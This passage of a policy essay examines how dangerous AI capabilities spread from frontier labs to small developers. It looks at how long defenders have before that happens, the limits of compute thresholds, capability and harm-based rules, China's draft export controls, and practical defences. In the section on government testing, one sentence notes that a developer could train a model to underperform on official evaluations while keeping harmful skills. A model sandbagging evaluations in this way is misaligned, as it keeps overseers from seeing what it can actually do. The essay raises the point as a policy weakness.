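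This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which also benefits the biggest spenders. Large companies have usually reached a new level of ability by the time small groups can afford last year's.

A simple version of the model gives the length of the delay. Suppose the cost of reaching any fixed ability falls by a factor *g* each year, and everyone benefits equally. A developer who spends *I* then reaches the ability before one who spends *i* by

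delay in years = log(I ÷ i) ÷ log g

If, for illustration, the cost of a given capability fell tenfold each year, a company that spends $1 billion would be three years ahead of a group that spends $1 million and six years ahead of a person who spends $1,000. If costs fell 100-fold a year, these delays would halve. Faster progress in efficiency therefore gives defenders less time, even if the ratio between the budgets stays the same.

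Leading developers can extend the delay before others catch up by raising their spending faster than their rivals and keeping their best methods secret. Releasing weights shortens it. The lag AISI measured in hacking, 4 to 7 months, is so short partly because other large developers train models and release the weights. Someone who wants a specialist model then pays only for the fine-tuning, as Avery did, for $1,500.

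Pilz and colleagues add that some tasks have a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them now gains little. On tasks like this, small models catch up with frontier models and don't fall behind again. Keeping a drone pointed at a truck and writing a plausible email may be close to such tasks, and a frontier model's extra ability is worth little for either.

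In contests against an opponent, a small advantage can decide the result. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, and the same is true of hacking. A specialist model can stay competitive in such contests only if someone keeps retraining it, and its owner may face defenders who have a frontier model.

### What the delay is worth to defenders

The developers that spend the most reach dangerous abilities first, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to require them to test for these abilities and share the results. Defenders can then use the stronger models before the abilities spread, for example to find and fix software flaws, which is the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

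How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get repaired every *h* months, the share still exposed after a delay of *d* months is

2^(−d/h)

If attackers get the ability after a six-month delay, and the number of exposed machines halves every three months (a hypothetical rate), a quarter of the machines are still exposed when the delay ends. If the number halves every year, 71% are. Either share may be enough for an attacker who needs only one victim. The calculation also assumes that defenders know about every flaw on the first day and that no attacker has the stronger model during the delay, but attackers have already stolen access to several frontier models.

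The delay is worth less where a defence takes longer to build than an attack. Pilz and colleagues name biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour the attacker. Puri makes the same point by comparing designing a biological weapon with producing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population. Pilz and colleagues think governments should watch for abilities that favour attackers and prepare to restrict their spread early, because superior models may not be enough to defend against them.

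Propaganda is also a problem because defenders can't fix readers' openness to persuasion the way they can fix a flawed program. A few months' notice might help a platform get better at detecting fake accounts, but it would do little about stories that spread through real influencers.

### What compute thresholds catch

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models in either group have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

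President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ and required developers to report their safety tests to the government. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters recognised that some specialist models might be dangerous at a smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

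The table compares these limits with ordinary and harmful uses of AI. The ordinary workloads are Puri's estimates. The two harmful workloads are calculated from Puri's inputs, assuming two operations per parameter per token and omitting the tenfold safety margins. The figure for the 7B model uses the standard rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| Activity or limit | What it counts | Operations |
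|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | Running a model | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Checking a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person organisation | Running a model | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Writing the emails for the phishing campaign | Running a model | 10¹⁵–8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Writing the posts for the disinformation campaign | Running a model | 10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | Running a model | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
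| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | Running a model | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine | Training | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |
| Training a 7B language model on 18 trillion tokens | Training | About 8 × 10²³ |
| EU threshold | Training | 10²⁵ |
| Revoked US threshold | Training | 10²⁶ |

Puri concludes that every ordinary workload needs more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would hit legitimate work first. The figures support only a weaker claim. The call centre needs less than either text campaign, and so does the email filter on Puri's figures. (Puri's inputs for the filter multiply to 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 given, which would put it level with the smaller campaigns.) The driving and protein workloads overlap with the campaigns, and only the recommendation engine clearly exceeds both. A lower limit would still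 fail, because this overlap means no threshold could separate the harmful campaigns from legitimate work such as the protein workload.

The two official thresholds don't count the computing used to run models, so lowering them could affect the campaigns only by covering the training of the small models the campaigns use. A threshold of 10²³ would cover the 7B model in the table, but also many harmless models from universities and small companies. It would come too late for the small models people have already downloaded. Fine-tuning adds so little computing that it would be hard to cover separately. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

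Compute thresholds can now miss large models too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If Biden's order were still in force, its threshold would not cover them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

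A fixed threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every nine months, as it did in image recognition, developers could by now match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 using about 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from a different field and an earlier decade. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to compensate, but it would then cover more and more ordinary developers.

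On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the computing used for leading models. Kaplan's statement four days later implies that the difference is less than tenfold for most recent Claude models. The threshold is therefore closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests, though this doesn't settle whether smaller developers could afford to comply.

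Developers are also looking for a better measure than computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in training methods, which computing power does not. But it doesn't capture anything the model learns later from reinforcement learning, the stage that makes many specialist models dangerous. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

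### Rules based on ability, use or harm

Gupta and Reddie would define a weaponised AI system by its capability and its user's intent. Their definition covers systems deliberately used to cause harm, and any system, whatever its size, with an "objective immediate capability" to cause it. A crop-monitoring model would count if it needed only a trivial change to find military targets, but not if it needed substantial retraining.

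Under one proposal, CAISI would continuously test AI systems for dangerous skills on secure government computers. The tests would measure what a system can accomplish, such as producing a working exploit, because a model can answer factual questions about a weapon without being able to help anyone make one. If a test showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its export limits.

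This would measure the danger much better than counting operations does. But the proposed response faces the problem Puri identifies, because mid-range chips have a huge number of ordinary buyers. The tests also depend on developers submitting their systems. A person who trains a malware model at home has no reason to submit it, and Puri notes that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on official tests while keeping its harmful skills.

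A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would block a model that threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This limit suits a model that could contribute to one disaster better than a small model that thousands of people use separately. The Ubiquiti fraud cost less than $50 million, and much of the harm from a program like DeepNude isn't financial or physical. A rule of this kind has to specify whether to add up such harms across all of a model's users.

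China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies and refer partly to how people use them. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That concern applies to a small specialist model as much as to a large general one. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

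The draft covers top-ranked general models and large computing clusters as well as particular uses, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so it would not affect the Alibaba model that Avery trained. It also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and APIs. As export rules, the controls don't restrict what someone inside China does with a model. They would affect misuse abroad mainly by delaying or stopping future releases of weights, although the ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

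A rule against harmful use can apply to a model of any size without restricting honest users. But most serious misuse is already a crime, and someone willing to commit fraud or murder is unlikely to obey a rule about software. Such rules are more useful against companies and public sellers, who are easier to identify and find, than against a person with a private model.

### Access limits, data filtering and defences

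Access limits can keep a new frontier ability from most attackers during the delay that Pilz and colleagues describe, but they don't stop people from using a specialist model they have already downloaded. Puri suggests that bans on the large services may push attackers towards small private models, though many of those attackers would then have a weaker tool.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has had limited results so far. Moonshot's filtered model remained good at hacking, and OpenAI's filtering made no clear difference to gpt-oss's biology scores.

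Whoever runs an open model can easily switch off the filters on what it writes and the hidden marks that identify its text or audio as artificial. Puri also points out that the script for a fraudulent call can look much like one for an honest sales call, so a filter that checks only the words can't reliably tell them apart.

Defences such as software updates, controls on dangerous chemicals and checks on unusual payments work regardless of which model an attacker used. A company that requires a second person to confirm every large transfer by telephone is harder to defraud, whether a criminal, a 7B model or Claude wrote the fraudulent email. Voice cloning makes this check less reliable if the criminal places the call, so the employee has to ring a number the company already holds.

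Such measures are difficult to put in place because millions of organisations have to adopt them separately. Puri cites surveys that found firms struggling to deal with AI threats, often because they lacked money, expertise or any obligation to act. Regulation could specify which protections they need, but a small hospital would still have to find someone to install them.
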